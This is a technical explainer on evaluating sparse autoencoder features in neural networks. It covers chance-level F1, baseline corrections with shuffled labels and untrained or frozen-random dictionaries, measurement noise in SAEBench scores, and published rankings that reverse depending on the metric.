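Rare concepts have a low chance level for any single feature, but not for the best match in a large dictionary. Suppose 10 of 1,000 inputs carry a concept, and each feature fires on 10 inputs chosen at random. If a feature and the concept share k inputs, precision and recall are both k/10, and so is F1. The probability of sharing exactly k inputs is

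P(k) = C(10, k) × C(990, 10 − k) / C(1000, 10)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n. The average overlap is 0.1 inputs, which gives an average F1 of only 0.01. To find the best score in a dictionary, multiply the probability of each overlap by the number of features:

| Shared inputs | F1 | Probability for one feature | Expected number among 1,000 features | Expected number among 100,000 features |
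|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 or more | 0.1 or more | 0.096 | 96 | 9,600 |
| 2 or more | 0.2 or more | 0.0039 | 3.9 | 390 |
| 3 or more | 0.3 or more | 0.000084 | 0.08 | 8.4 |
| 4 or more | 0.4 or more | 0.000001 | 0.001 | 0.1 |

In a dictionary of 1,000 features, about four reach an F1 of 0.2, and the best F1 is exactly 0.2 about 90% of the time. In a dictionary of 100,000 features, the best F1 is 0.3 about 90% of the time.

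More data greatly lowers the F1 that random features can reach by chance. With 100 positives in 10,000 inputs, the best of 100,000 random features that each fire on 100 inputs has an F1 of only 0.07 or 0.08. The number of positives matters as well as the number of inputs. For the 100 dogs in the running example, the best of 100,000 such features would have an F1 of about 0.24, well below feature A's 0.75.

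### Four corrections and their null hypotheses

**A second split.** One can choose the best feature on half of the inputs and score it on the other half, as Simon and Zou did for proteins. The null hypothesis is that the chosen feature's score on the first half was due to luck. In the example with 10 positives, its expected F1 falls from 0.3 to 0.01 on new data. But the feature that always fires keeps its F1 of 0.18 for "dog", because that score never depended on luck. Related inputs, such as passages from the same document, should stay in the same half.

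In a shuffled-label test, one reassigns the labels to inputs at random and reruns the whole matching procedure, repeating both steps many times. The null hypothesis is that the labels are unrelated to every feature. Shuffling preserves the concept's prevalence, how often each feature fires, and how the features overlap, so it accounts for both the chance level of F1 and the search for the best match. Moving each input's labels as a block also preserves how concepts co-occur. The resulting floor can be high. Setlur and colleagues got a median F1 of about 0.5 for whole proteins on shuffled data.

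**An untrained dictionary.** Beating shuffled labels doesn't show that an autoencoder has learned anything. If dogs differ from other images in many directions of activation space, some random directions will detect them too. Klotz and colleagues therefore subtract the score of an autoencoder with random weights, the same number of features and the same matching rule:

delta score = matched F1 − matched F1 of the untrained autoencoder

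The null hypothesis is that training the dictionary adds nothing to what random features already extract from the model's activations. The untrained autoencoder's score rose steadily as the dictionary grew from 128 to 4,096 features, for both image datasets and both image models. Once this score was subtracted from the trained autoencoders' scores, larger dictionaries no longer always scored higher. For birds and the image model CLIP, one autoencoder design scored highest with 512 features and the Matryoshka design with 256. The correction also showed that activation strength was a poor rule for matching single features to bird attributes, because the trained autoencoders scored below the untrained one under that rule.

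The baseline should also have about the same number of active features per input, since F1 depends on how often features fire. Subtracting a high baseline lowers the maximum possible score. Suppose a small dictionary scores 0.65 with a baseline of 0.10, and a large one scores 0.75 with a baseline of 0.25. Their delta scores are 0.55 and 0.50, so the small dictionary ranks higher. Dividing each delta score by the maximum possible improvement over its baseline gives 0.61 and 0.67, which reverses the ranking.

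**An expected value.** The adjusted Rand index makes this last adjustment, dividing the improvement over chance by the maximum possible improvement. The same formula works for F1:

adjusted F1 = (F1 − expected F1) / (1 − expected F1)

If a feature fires on f of N inputs and c inputs carry the concept, the F1 expected by chance is 2fc / [N(f + c)]. For "dog", this is 0.075 for A and 0.12 for D, and correcting for it lowers their scores from 0.75 to 0.73 and from 0.80 to 0.77. The score of the feature that always fires drops to exactly 0. The formula assumes a single feature that fires at random at a fixed rate, so it does not correct for choosing the best feature from a dictionary. The best of 100,000 random features in the earlier example still has an adjusted F1 of 0.29.

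For clusterings, Tiffeau-Mayer notes that the correction for chance depends on the assumed model of randomness. The expected value when inputs are shuffled with cluster sizes fixed differs from the expected value when clusterings are drawn from all those with the same number of clusters.

| Correction | Null hypothesis | What it leaves in the score |
|---|---|---|
| Second split | The winning feature was lucky on the first half | The chance level due to prevalence |
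| Shuffled labels | No feature is related to the labels | Anything random directions can detect |
| Untrained dictionary | Training the dictionary adds nothing | Whatever the baseline fails to match, such as firing rates |
| Expected value | One feature fires at random at its usual rate | The gain from searching many features |

One can combine these corrections, for example by choosing features on one split and scoring them on another for both the trained and the untrained dictionary, and then comparing the scores.

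### Scores that don't notice training

A score meant to measure what an autoencoder has learned should be lower for one that has learned nothing. Klotz and colleagues checked this by comparing trained autoencoders with an untrained one and with random activations. Matched F1 was clearly lower in both cases, even without subtracting a baseline, and so was their image-editing score.

Three scores from earlier work did less well:

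- The MonoSemanticity score measures how similar the images that activate a feature are to each other. It hardly changed on either dataset.
- The Feature Monosemanticity Score is based on how well a trained predictor can relate features to labeled attributes. It failed to separate the conditions for birds but not for everyday scenes.
- A neighborhood score called CKNNA measures whether inputs that are close together in the model's activations remain close in the autoencoder's features. It fell for random activations but was higher for the untrained autoencoder than for the trained ones.

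The neighborhood metric is probably working correctly. Random projections tend to preserve distances, so an untrained autoencoder can keep neighbors together without having a single meaningful feature. The MonoSemanticity score applies to single features, and the researchers acknowledge that it was not intended to be averaged over a whole autoencoder.

### Dictionaries with frozen random parts

A completely untrained autoencoder is an easy opponent. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) made the comparison harder by fixing only the encoder or the decoder at random values and training the rest. They tested three baselines:

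- **Frozen decoder:** the decoder's directions stay at their random starting values. In the main results, the researchers drew them so that they shared the overall covariance of real activations.
- **Soft-frozen decoder:** each direction can move, but its cosine similarity to its starting value must stay at 0.8 or above.
- **Frozen encoder:** the encoder's weights stay random, while the firing thresholds and the decoder are trained.

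The motivation came partly from synthetic data, where good reconstruction was weak evidence that an autoencoder had found the right features. The data had 3,200 true directions in a space of 100 dimensions. When some directions were much more common than others, four autoencoder designs each explained 71% of the variance in the activations, but three of them recovered only 7–9% of the true directions, mainly the most common, and the fourth recovered 43%.

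The tests on real activations used autoencoders trained on 500 million tokens. The table shows one design with 73,728 features, 160 of them active at a time, on a middle layer of Gemma 2 2B. Probing scores are accuracies. Causal editing measures whether changing features can alter one fact about an entity, such as a city's country, without changing others.

| Version | Explained variance | Probing, one feature | Probing, five features | Causal editing |
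|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.852 | 0.721 | 0.849 | 0.720 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.785 | 0.659 | 0.723 | 0.728 |
| Frozen decoder | 0.570 | 0.692 | 0.797 | 0.554 |
| Frozen encoder | 0.475 | 0.638 | 0.731 | 0.641 |

They also had a language model describe 200 features from each version and predict from each description which texts would activate the feature. Average accuracy was 0.90 for the fully trained autoencoder and 0.88 for the soft-frozen one. With a frozen encoder, about 30% of features still scored above 0.7.

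Korznikov and colleagues conclude that the baselines match trained autoencoders and that current metrics can't establish that features are meaningful. They attribute the probing results partly to scale, since some of the tens of thousands of features will correlate with any concept. Splitting the data again would not remove this effect, because the benchmark already reports accuracy on separate test data. The random features must therefore detect something present in the activations.

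### How close the baselines really come

"Match" is too strong a word for these results, because no single baseline comes close on every metric. The headline comparison for probing (0.69 against 0.72) uses the frozen decoder, while the one for editing (0.73 against 0.72) uses the soft-frozen decoder. The frozen decoder scores much lower on editing, as does the soft-frozen decoder on probing with five features.

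Guessing also gives a probing accuracy of 0.5, so the ratio of two raw accuracies is misleading. With one feature, the trained autoencoder scores 0.221 above guessing. The frozen encoder scores 0.138 above guessing, which is 62% of the trained autoencoder's margin, and the frozen decoder reaches 87% of that margin.

The researchers' own significance tests support the same conclusion. Across two models, three layers and two autoencoder designs, full training was significantly better in all 30 comparisons of explained variance, 21 of 30 comparisons of single-feature probing and 20 of 30 comparisons of editing. With three seeds per version, the comparisons that found no significant difference are weak evidence that the versions are equal. The editing score was also uninformative on some layers. It averages how often the target fact changes and how often other facts stay the same, so an edit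 that did nothing would score about 0.5. On a later layer of Gemma 2 2B, every version scored between 0.49 and 0.51.

A more basic objection is that an autoencoder with a frozen decoder can still learn to detect concepts. Probing and F1 depend only on when features fire, which the encoder determines, and two of the three baselines have a fully trained encoder. Directions in the soft-frozen decoder can also move well away from their random starting values. A direction with a cosine of 0.8 to its starting value can still have a cosine of 0.6 with any chosen direction perpendicular to that value, whereas two random directions in 2,304 dimensions have a cosine close to zero. Tightening the limit from 0.8 to 0.95 reduces the 0.6 to 0.31. With the tighter limit, single-feature probing fell from 0.659 to 0.637 and editing from 0.728 to 0.681, so most of the performance did not depend on the looser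 limit.

Chanin ran a stricter version of the comparison on a published autoencoder with 16,000 features. One variant kept the encoder but shuffled the decoder's directions among the features. The other had random weights throughout and a single threshold, which Chanin set to give the same average number of active features. The six tests come from SAEBench:

| Test | Trained | Shuffled decoder | Random weights |
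|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse probing, five features | 0.858 | 0.857 | 0.744 |
| Sae-probes, five features | 0.881 | 0.881 | 0.745 |
| Automated interpretation | 0.790 | 0.790 | 0.694 |
| Targeted probe perturbation, 10 features | 0.046 | 0.004 | 0.002 |
| Spurious correlation removal, 10 features | 0.208 | −0.002 | −0.002 |
| RAVEL (causal editing) | 0.697 | 0.290 | 0.291 |

Sae-probes is a form of sparse probing with 113 datasets instead of five. Targeted probe perturbation removes features tied to one class and measures whether this harms detection of that class more than detection of other classes. Spurious correlation removal uses the same kind of deletion to correct a biased classifier.

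Random weights scored lower on all six tests, which counts against the claim that random features do as well as trained ones. The evidence is weak for targeted probe perturbation, where the trained score varied by 0.029 between runs. The frozen baselines had some trained parts, unlike the random-weight variant, so their results don't contradict this one. But the probing floor is about 0.74, not 0.5, and Chanin warns that a reader could mistake a random projection for a weak but meaningful autoencoder. Shuffling the decoder made no difference to the first three tests, which confirms that they depend only on the encoder.

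A more demanding test of feature names also separates trained dictionaries from random ones. In *SAE-Audit*, Shen (2026) had one language model name features from an autoencoder trained on Llama 3.1 8B, and accepted a name only if a second model could use it to identify held-out passages that activated the feature, with a Matthews correlation of at least 0.7. Only 1,772 of 11,082 names passed. When Shen fitted predictors of clinical trial outcomes on a random dictionary instead of the trained one, the share of the predictors' features that could be named was roughly half as large.

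Korznikov and colleagues say they are criticizing how sparse autoencoders are evaluated, not rejecting the method. They recommend training all three baselines alongside any new design, with several seeds, and reporting the gap between the design and the baselines separately for each metric. Later work has begun to include such controls. *Decomposing Earth Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), which analyzes models of satellite data, includes 18 runs with a frozen random decoder.

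### Random models

A different control trains the autoencoder as usual, but on a randomized model. This tests the null hypothesis that the model's own training contributes nothing to the score. *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* reports that, in many settings, autoencoders trained on randomly initialized Pythia models have interpretation and reconstruction scores similar to those from trained models. *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (2026) also found high interpretation scores for a random GPT-2, but the features did not recur when the autoencoder was retrained with another seed. It proposes stability across seeds as an additional check.

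High scores on a random model can reflect real matches. Even random layers pass on information about which word is present, so a feature can match a particular word without reflecting anything the model learned. Simon and Zou's shuffled protein model fits this explanation, since its features matched single amino acids but no domains or binding sites. The scores therefore depend as much on the choice of concepts as on the choice of metric.

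### Noise from scoring the same autoencoder again

Even a real difference from a baseline may be smaller than the noise in the measurement. Chanin scored one published autoencoder, with 65,000 features on a middle layer of Gemma 2 2B, five times on each SAEBench test. Only the random seed changed, so any spread in the scores came from the test itself. This spread can be expressed as the coefficient of variation, which is the standard deviation divided by the mean.

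| Test | Mean | Standard deviation | Coefficient of variation | Smallest reliable difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sae-probes, one feature | 0.763 | 0.001 | 0.2% | 0.004 |
| Sae-probes, five features | 0.800 | 0.002 | 0.2% | 0.008 |
| RAVEL, combined score | 0.706 | 0.001 | 0.2% | 0.004 |
| Sparse probing, five features | 0.852 | 0.003 | 0.3% | 0.012 |
| Automated interpretation | 0.839 | 0.004 | 0.5% | 0.016 |
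| Sparse probing, one feature | 0.722 | 0.009 | 1.2% | 0.035 |
| RAVEL, target fact changed | 0.676 | 0.019 | 2.8% | 0.075 |
| Targeted probe perturbation, 500 features | 0.345 | 0.010 | 2.8% | 0.039 |
| Spurious correlation removal, 10 features | 0.174 | 0.008 | 4.4% | 0.031 |
| Spurious correlation removal, 500 features | 0.351 | 0.022 | 6.2% | 0.086 |
| Targeted probe perturbation, 50 features | 0.094 | 0.021 | 23% | 0.083 |

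The last column is the gap that two autoencoders, each scored once, must exceed before one can call it real at the 95% level. If each score has standard deviation s, their difference has standard deviation s√2. Because s itself comes from only five runs, the multiplier comes from a t-distribution with four degrees of freedom:

smallest reliable difference = 2.776 × √2 × s ≈ 3.93s

With S runs per autoencoder, the formula becomes t × s × √(2/S), where t has 2S − 2 degrees of freedom. This gives about 2.3s for three runs and 1.5s for five. (Chanin's text gives 1.6s and 1.0s, which are lower than the formula implies.)

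The coefficient of variation is a poor way to compare tests because it depends on where the scale starts. For single-feature sparse probing it is 1.2%, but it rises to 4.1% when scores are measured from the guessing level of 0.5. That is about the same as for spurious correlation removal with 10 features. It is better to divide the gap between random and trained autoencoders by the smallest reliable difference. This gives roughly 100 distinguishable steps for the combined RAVEL score, 17 for sae-probes with five features, and only six for automated interpretation. These figures are rough because the gaps and the noise come from different autoencoders.

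### Reading a leaderboard

Suppose a leaderboard lists two autoencoders at 0.74 and 0.72 on single-feature sparse probing. The gap of 0.02 is below 0.035, so they are tied. A gap of only 0.01 on sae-probes with five features would exceed the threshold of 0.008. To apply the thresholds to a whole table:

1. Find the exact test and setting. For targeted probe perturbation, the threshold at 50 features is twice that at 500.
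2. Check how many times the authors scored each autoencoder, and adjust the threshold with the formula.
3. Treat entries whose gap is smaller than the threshold as tied, even if the table prints three decimals.
4. Be stricter about the best of many entries. If ten autoencoders are equally good, the highest and lowest scores will still differ by about 3.1s on average, and by more than 3.93s about one time in seven.
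5. Look for repeated training runs as well as repeated scoring.

The thresholds are approximate for other autoencoders. When Chanin ran the same test on three more, for GPT-2, Llama 3.1 and Gemma 2, its standard deviation varied by a factor of up to about two.

The fifth step matters because the thresholds cover only the noise in scoring. Chanin also trained four similar Matryoshka variants with three seeds each. The variants differed by clearly more than chance on only seven of 34 scores. On single-feature sparse probing, a different variant came first with each training seed. A developer who trained each variant once could have picked a "best" design that would not come first with another seed, however often they repeated the scoring.

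Low noise also doesn't make a score valid. With 500 features removed, scores on both targeted probe perturbation and spurious correlation removal fell as autoencoders trained, so the autoencoder that reliably scores higher on either metric could be the less trained one.

Scoring the same autoencoder again with fixed labels gives the same matched F1, but only because the inputs haven't changed. Feature A's recall of 0.6 on 100 dogs has a standard error of about 0.05, and the same recall on 10 dogs would have a standard error of about 0.15. To estimate the uncertainty of a matched score, one can resample the inputs many times and choose the feature again each time.

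## Published rankings that change with the metric

For the concept "dog", feature A ranks above feature D by precision and below it by F1. In published comparisons, the ranking of whole autoencoders also changes with the metric, so the choice of metric can determine which design other researchers build on. A change in ranking is evidence that two metrics disagree only if the score gap under each metric exceeds the noise. Even then, the metrics may not contradict each other, because they may measure different properties.

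### Reconstruction and recovered features

The clearest reversal comes from SynthSAEBench, where the true directions are known. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso generate each artificial activation vector as follows:

1. Take 16,384 random directions of length 1 in 768 dimensions, adjusted to reduce their overlap. The average direction still has a cosine of about 0.15 with its closest neighbor.
2. Draw which directions are active. Their base frequencies follow a power law, from 40% of inputs down to 0.05%, and some directions tend to occur together.
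3. Apply a hierarchy to 10,880 of the directions, which form 128 trees. A direction can be active only if its parent is, and siblings exclude each other, as "dog" and "bird" might under "animal".
4. Draw a strength for each active direction, with a mean between 4 and 5. A stronger parent also makes its children stronger.
5. Add up the active directions, multiplied by their strengths, and add a constant vector.

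They trained five autoencoder designs, each with 4,096 features, on 200 million such vectors, using five random seeds at every L0. The standard L1 design penalizes the sum of the activations. BatchTopK keeps only the largest activations in each batch of inputs, and JumpReLU learns a firing threshold for each feature. The Matryoshka design had nested dictionaries of 128, 512, 2,048 and 4,096 features, and each dictionary had to reconstruct the input using only its own features.

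Matching Pursuit, the fifth design, has no separate encoder. It picks the feature whose direction best fits the activation vector, subtracts that feature's contribution, and repeats this on the remainder for a fixed number of rounds.

Matching Pursuit explained the most variance in the activation vectors but did poorly on F1 and the mean correlation coefficient. Matryoshka autoencoders had the best F1 and mean correlation coefficient but reconstructed poorly. The spread between seeds was too small to see in the plots for most designs, so noise does not explain the reversal.

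To find the cause, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso varied the number of dimensions from 256 to 1,536. With fewer dimensions, the directions overlap more. Greater overlap lowered the explained variance of every design except Matching Pursuit. Its explained variance rose, while its F1 and mean correlation coefficient fell. They conclude that Matching Pursuit uses the overlap to fit the vectors with the wrong features.

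A rough calculation shows how this could work. Suppose the remainder after several rounds is unrelated to any of 4,096 random directions. The best-fitting direction would still remove about 6% of the remainder's squared length in 256 dimensions and about 1% in 1,536 dimensions. Each round therefore improves the reconstruction, even when the chosen feature corresponds to nothing in the input.

Reconstruction and F1 measure different things here, and comparison with the known directions shows that reconstruction is the wrong guide to matching concepts. The result is weaker evidence of how far ahead Matryoshka autoencoders would be on real data, because two thirds of the synthetic directions belong to a hierarchy and nested dictionaries encourage an autoencoder to learn general features before specific ones. The reported variations make the hierarchy deeper but never remove it.

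The gap in F1 between the best autoencoders (about 0.88) and supervised probes (0.97) also depends partly on the scoring rule. The researchers chose the threshold that maximized F1 for each probe, but counted an autoencoder feature as firing whenever it was above zero. The probes' average covers the 4,096 most frequent directions, while the autoencoders' average covers learned features, several of which may match the same direction.

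### Correct directions with incorrect firing

F1 and the mean correlation coefficient both compare features with the known truth, but the best L0 can depend on which metric is used. Chanin trained the same five designs at seven L0 values from 15 to 45. As L0 increased, F1 fell steadily for four of the designs and peaked at an L0 of about 25 to 30 for the fifth, Matryoshka. The mean correlation coefficient rose gently or leveled off. A researcher selecting by F1 would therefore choose the lowest L0 tested for four of the designs, while one selecting by the mean correlation coefficient would often choose a higher value.

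The rankings change because F1 penalizes extra firing and the mean correlation coefficient does not. Suppose a feature matches the true "dog" direction exactly and fires on all 100 dogs, but also fires weakly on 100 other inputs. Its cosine similarity with the true direction is 1, while its F1 is 0.67. Both scores are correct, but they measure different parts of the autoencoder.

Greater variation in firing strength raises the mean correlation coefficient and lowers F1, and it can also change how the autoencoder designs rank. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso raised the standard deviation of the strengths from 0.5 to as much as 10. At high standard deviations, standard L1 autoencoders had the best mean correlation coefficient, and the researchers don't know why. These autoencoders had done poorly on all metrics in a separate test with a deeper hierarchy.

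F1 is also hard to interpret at the highest standard deviations. Since the mean strength is between 4 and 5, a standard deviation of 10 makes about a third of the drawn strengths negative, and the generator replaces these with zero. The paper's definition still counts those directions as active, although they contribute nothing to the vector. If the labels follow that definition, a feature that fired only when its direction had a strength above zero, and every time it did, would have a recall of about 0.67 and an F1 of about 0.80. Some of the fall in F1 may therefore come from labels that no detector could match.

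The choice between the two scores also affects which benchmarks look valid. Chanin computed rank correlations across the 35 synthetic autoencoders between each benchmark and the two scores against the truth. The table shows the two SAEBench tests that delete features, on directions that the autoencoders should have learned:

| Test | Features deleted | Correlation with mean correlation coefficient | Correlation with F1 |
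|---|---|---|---|
| Targeted probe perturbation | 10 | −0.03 | −0.69 |
| Targeted probe perturbation | 500 | 0.60 | −0.49 |
| Spurious correlation removal | 10 | 0.65 | 0.41 |
| Spurious correlation removal | 500 | −0.64 | −0.42 |

With 500 deletions, targeted probe perturbation looks fairly good when judged by the mean correlation coefficient but misleading when judged by F1. Differences in L0 may explain part of this, because the 35 autoencoders include seven L0 values per design, and any score that rises with L0 will tend to agree with the mean correlation coefficient and disagree with F1.

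Spurious correlation removal's relationship to both scores changes sign with the number of deletions. Even at the usual setting of 10, the test ranked an artificial autoencoder made from the true directions and true firing below 11 of the 35 trained ones. This ranking reflects a flaw in the test rather than a different standard for a good feature.

### Agreement among benchmark scores

Real language models have no known truth that could settle such disagreements. Chanin therefore measured how often SAEBench scores agree, using two groups of four autoencoders for Gemma 2 2B. The first group combined two designs, BatchTopK and Matryoshka, with two L0 values, 50 and 100. The second contained four Matryoshka variants that differed only in how many nested dictionaries they sampled at each training step.

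For each group, Chanin ranked the autoencoders by every score and calculated the average Spearman correlation between the rankings. Chanin left out of the average any score that varied less across autoencoders than between training checkpoints.

| Group | Scores compared | Average rank correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Different designs and L0 values | 30 | 0.44 |
| Similar Matryoshka variants | 17 | 0.08 |

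Even 0.44 is only moderate agreement. Many of the 30 scores also come from the same test at different settings, such as sparse probing with one, two or five features, which probably raises the average.

The value of 0.08 means that, for similar autoencoders, the order on one score barely helps predict the order on another. In one case, sparse probing with one feature and with 10 features had a correlation of −0.4. This is weak evidence of a reversal because four autoencoders can appear in only 24 orders, and two random rankings would have a correlation of −0.4 or lower 37.5% of the time.

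The rankings were also unstable across training seeds. The average correlation between rankings from different seeds was −0.33 for probing with one feature and 0.13 for probing with 10 features. Since neither setting produced consistent rankings across seeds, the disagreement between the two settings is best treated as noise.

There is better evidence for a disagreement between reconstruction error and sae-probes, the form of sparse probing with 113 datasets. The four variants ranked in the same order on reconstruction error for all three training seeds, with the variant that sampled one nested dictionary first. The variant that sampled two dictionaries came first every time on sae-probes with five features per probe. Both scores varied more between variants than chance would explain. Three seeds are still few, since picking one of the four variants at random for each seed would give the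 same winner all three times with a probability of 1 in 16.

### Matched F1 and edited images

Klotz and colleagues found that a larger dictionary can match labels better but respond less reliably when the labeled property changes. Their test uses an image generator to add or remove one property, then checks whether the matched features switch on or off accordingly between the two pictures in each pair.

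This test can reverse a ranking. Suppose 100 images contain a ball, and a feature for tennis courts fires on 90 of them and on 10 images without a ball. Its F1 is 0.90. Another feature responds to the ball but fires on only 60 of the 100 and on no other images, so its F1 is 0.75. If an editor removes the ball and leaves the court, the court feature keeps firing and scores 0 on the edit test. The ball feature switches off in the 60 images where it had fired, so it scores 0.6.

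Klotz and colleagues trained four designs with dictionaries of 128 to 4,096 features on two image models, CLIP and DINOv2. TopK, which keeps a fixed number of active features for each image, took the place of the L1 and Matching Pursuit designs. These are the results for CLIP with coalitions of up to three features, where matched F1 is the improvement over an untrained autoencoder:

| Images | Design | Matched F1 as the dictionary grows | Response to edits as the dictionary grows |
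|---|---|---|---|
| Birds | TopK | rises to a peak at 2,048 | peaks early, then falls sharply |
| Birds | BatchTopK | peaks at 512 | follows matched F1 closely |
| Birds | Matryoshka | peaks at 256 | follows matched F1 closely |
| Birds | JumpReLU | dips at 256, then rises to 4,096 | stays roughly level |
| Scenes | TopK, BatchTopK | rises, then levels off | falls in the larger dictionaries |
| Scenes | JumpReLU | levels off at about 2,048 | falls only at 4,096 |
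| Scenes | Matryoshka | rises, then levels off | peaks at 2,048 |

The ranking reverses most clearly for TopK on birds, where selecting by matched F1 gives a dictionary of 2,048 features and selecting by response to edits gives a much smaller one. For BatchTopK and Matryoshka on birds, both scores lead to about the same choice.

Klotz and colleagues interpret the falling response as a loss of interpretability and recommend moderate dictionary sizes. A possible cause is that larger dictionaries have more features for contexts, such as tennis courts, that correlate with a label. Subtracting the score of an untrained autoencoder would not remove matches between these features and the label, because the trained autoencoder has learned the context.

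The edited images could also contribute. The researchers trained image classifiers on the original photographs to help filter the pairs. When they applied these classifiers to the edited images, F1 averaged over classes fell from 0.42 to 0.28 for bird attributes and from 0.62 to 0.37 for objects. The edited images therefore differ from the photographs in ways that affect a detector, and narrow features in a large dictionary might be especially sensitive to these differences.

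Some pairs are also wrong. People checked every scene the researchers kept, but for birds they mainly checked the pairs the classifier had flagged. In a blind recheck of unflagged bird pairs, reviewers rejected 10.7%. Such errors lower every autoencoder's score, so they are unlikely to reverse a ranking by themselves.

The effect also depended on the image model. With DINOv2, the response to edits fell less for coalitions, and Matryoshka autoencoders responded best to edits of birds when the dictionaries were largest. The evidence therefore supports checking the response to edits whenever the dictionary size changes, but it does not establish one best size.

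The results also depend on the matching rule. Coalitions had higher matched F1 than best match, and their response to edits declined less in several large dictionaries. For JumpReLU on birds with CLIP, the response with best match declined beyond 512 features, while the response with coalitions stayed roughly level. For TopK on birds with DINOv2, the response fell sharply with best match and less sharply with coalitions.

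Splitting could plausibly explain this difference. If a large dictionary divides a concept among several features, each feature responds only to edits that affect its part, while a coalition can cover several parts. But splitting would normally also lower a small coalition's matched F1, so it does not explain why TopK's matched F1 rose while its response to edits fell.

### Purity and coverage in image models

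*Towards Open-Ended Visual Scientific Discovery with Sparse Autoencoders* compares sparse autoencoders with three older ways to decompose a network's activations. K-means assigns each image patch to one cluster. Principal component analysis (PCA) describes patches with directions that capture as much variance as possible, and semi-nonnegative matrix factorization (SemiNMF) describes them as sums of learned directions with weights that can't be negative. The paper fits every method to activations of the vision model DINOv3 on ImageNet photographs, then compares the resulting features with labeled objects in the ADE20K scene dataset.

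The table gives reconstruction error as a fraction of the error from always predicting the average activation. The probe score is how much the single best feature for each class reduces prediction loss, compared with using no feature. The last two columns give purity for the top 16 patches and the share of 151 classes for which some feature has an average precision of at least 0.3.

| Method | Reconstruction error | Active features | Probe score | Purity | Coverage |
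|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| K-means | 0.508 | 1 | 0.001 | 0.795 | 0.026 |
| PCA | 0.288 | 256 | 0.259 | 0.612 | 0.079 |
| SemiNMF | 0.298 | 256 | 0.209 | 0.696 | 0.079 |
| Basic autoencoder | 0.166 | 379 | 0.441 | 0.748 | 0.264 |
| Matryoshka | 0.591 | 6.5 | 0.402 | 0.808 | 0.405 |
| Matryoshka with TopK | 0.207 | 64 | 0.479 | 0.788 | 0.576 |

Among the first four methods, k-means has the highest purity but the lowest probe score, coverage and mean average precision (0.031, compared with 0.224 for the basic autoencoder). The paper's text says that autoencoders lead on purity too, but the purity it reports is higher for k-means than for the basic autoencoder.

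Much of this reversal occurs because k-means divides the patches into 16,384 clusters. A small cluster of very similar patches can easily contain 16 patches of the same class, which is enough for a purity of 1. But if k-means spread the patches evenly over its clusters, a class that makes up 1% of the patches would fill about 160 clusters. Each would contain less than 1% of the class, too little for a high average precision.

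The paper describes k-means and PCA as competitive on the trade-off between reconstruction and sparsity. The basic autoencoder has a lower reconstruction error than either, but uses more active features. K-means does better than the Matryoshka autoencoder on both metrics, with a lower error and fewer active features. But it covers only four of the 151 classes, while the Matryoshka autoencoder covers 61.

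The ranking of the three autoencoders also changes with the metric. The Matryoshka version ranks first on purity and last on the probe score. The basic version ranks first on reconstruction, second on the probe score and last on coverage. But they differ in number of active features by a factor of almost 60, so the table does not isolate the effect of the design.

Changing the vision model produces another large reversal. Using Matryoshka autoencoders with TopK, the study obtained a lower reconstruction error on Perception Encoder (0.120) than on DINOv3 (0.207), but much worse coverage (0.092 compared with 0.576). The lower error does not mean that the autoencoder learned better features, because it was measured on different activations and with twice as many active features.

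For each configuration, the researchers swept the training settings and selected the autoencoder with the lowest probe loss on training data, so probe loss had already influenced the table before the comparison began. Selecting by purity or reconstruction could have chosen different autoencoders and changed the ranking.

### Earlier reversals in explanations and disentanglement

An earlier example concerns explanations of neurons instead of autoencoders. Bills and colleagues used GPT-4 to explain about 300,000 neurons of GPT-2 XL. They scored each explanation by having GPT-4 predict the neuron's activations and correlating the predictions with the real ones on a small sample. In *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*, Huang and colleagues tested 300 of the roughly 1,700 explanations that had scored at least 0.8.

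Huang and colleagues had a language model list words or phrases that fit each neuron's explanation, put them in sentences and checked whether the neuron fired. They also checked whether the explanation applied to text on which the neuron did fire. With the neuron as the detector, mean precision was 0.50, mean recall was 0.64 and mean F1 was only 0.56. For example, a neuron described as responding to "days of the week" fired on "Wednesday" and "Philadelphia" but not on "Thursday".

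The sampling rule accounts for much of the gap. The original correlation used five passages that activated the neuron strongly and five random ones. This is a small version of top-and-random sampling, which rarely reveals that an explanation is too broad.

Among the 300 explanations, the correlation between F1 and the original score was −0.1. This is weaker evidence of a reversal than it appears, because the sample includes only the top 0.6% of explanations. If the two scores were jointly normal with a correlation of 0.5 across all neurons, their correlation in this top group would be only about 0.17. The original score did not identify the best of the high-scoring explanations, but this does not show that a low-scoring explanation would have had a better F1.

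F1 also depended on the scoring procedure. Training a probe on 16 neurons with similar explanations raised mean F1 to 0.73, but a probe trained on 16 randomly chosen neurons reached 0.69, so most of that score did not depend on choosing neurons by their explanations.

The same problem appeared on a larger scale in disentanglement research. In *A Sober Look at the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations*, Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2020) trained more than 14,000 models with six methods on eight datasets and implemented seven disentanglement scores. Which representations counted as disentangled sometimes depended on the score.

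Locatello and colleagues trace the systematic differences between scores to how disentanglement is defined and how it is estimated. Under some definitions, a score is computed by changing a known property of the data and examining the effect on the representation. Under others, it is computed by building a table of relationships between properties and numbers in the representation, then summarizing the table. Even two scores with similar definitions can differ if they estimate those relationships differently.

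They also found that random seeds and training settings seemed to matter more than the choice of method. A ranking based on one run of each method could therefore change with a different seed or settings, even under the same metric. As with the similar Matryoshka variants, distinguishing an unstable ranking from a real disagreement between scores requires training each method several times.

### Rankings that stayed the same

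The main SynthSAEBench result held under many changes to the data. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso varied the strength and structure of the correlations between directions, how often the directions were active, how much their strengths varied, and the depth of the hierarchy. Matching Pursuit continued to lead on reconstruction. Matryoshka autoencoders generally led on F1 and the mean correlation coefficient, except that L1 autoencoders led on the latter when the directions' strengths varied widely.

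BatchTopK and JumpReLU scored similarly on every metric used, so changing the metric gives little reason to switch between them. Their F1 scores were nearly identical at L0 values of 20 and 25, and they were also similar in reconstruction and mean correlation coefficient.

In Klotz and colleagues' experiments, coalitions had higher matched F1 than best match for all four designs, both image sets and both image models. Their two scores, matched F1 and the response to edits, also led to similar choices for the number of active features. With CLIP and TopK dictionaries of 1,024 features, matched F1 for birds was highest with 16 or 32 active features, and the response to edits peaked at 16. For scenes, matched F1 was stable up to 32 active features and then declined, while the response to edits peaked at 32.

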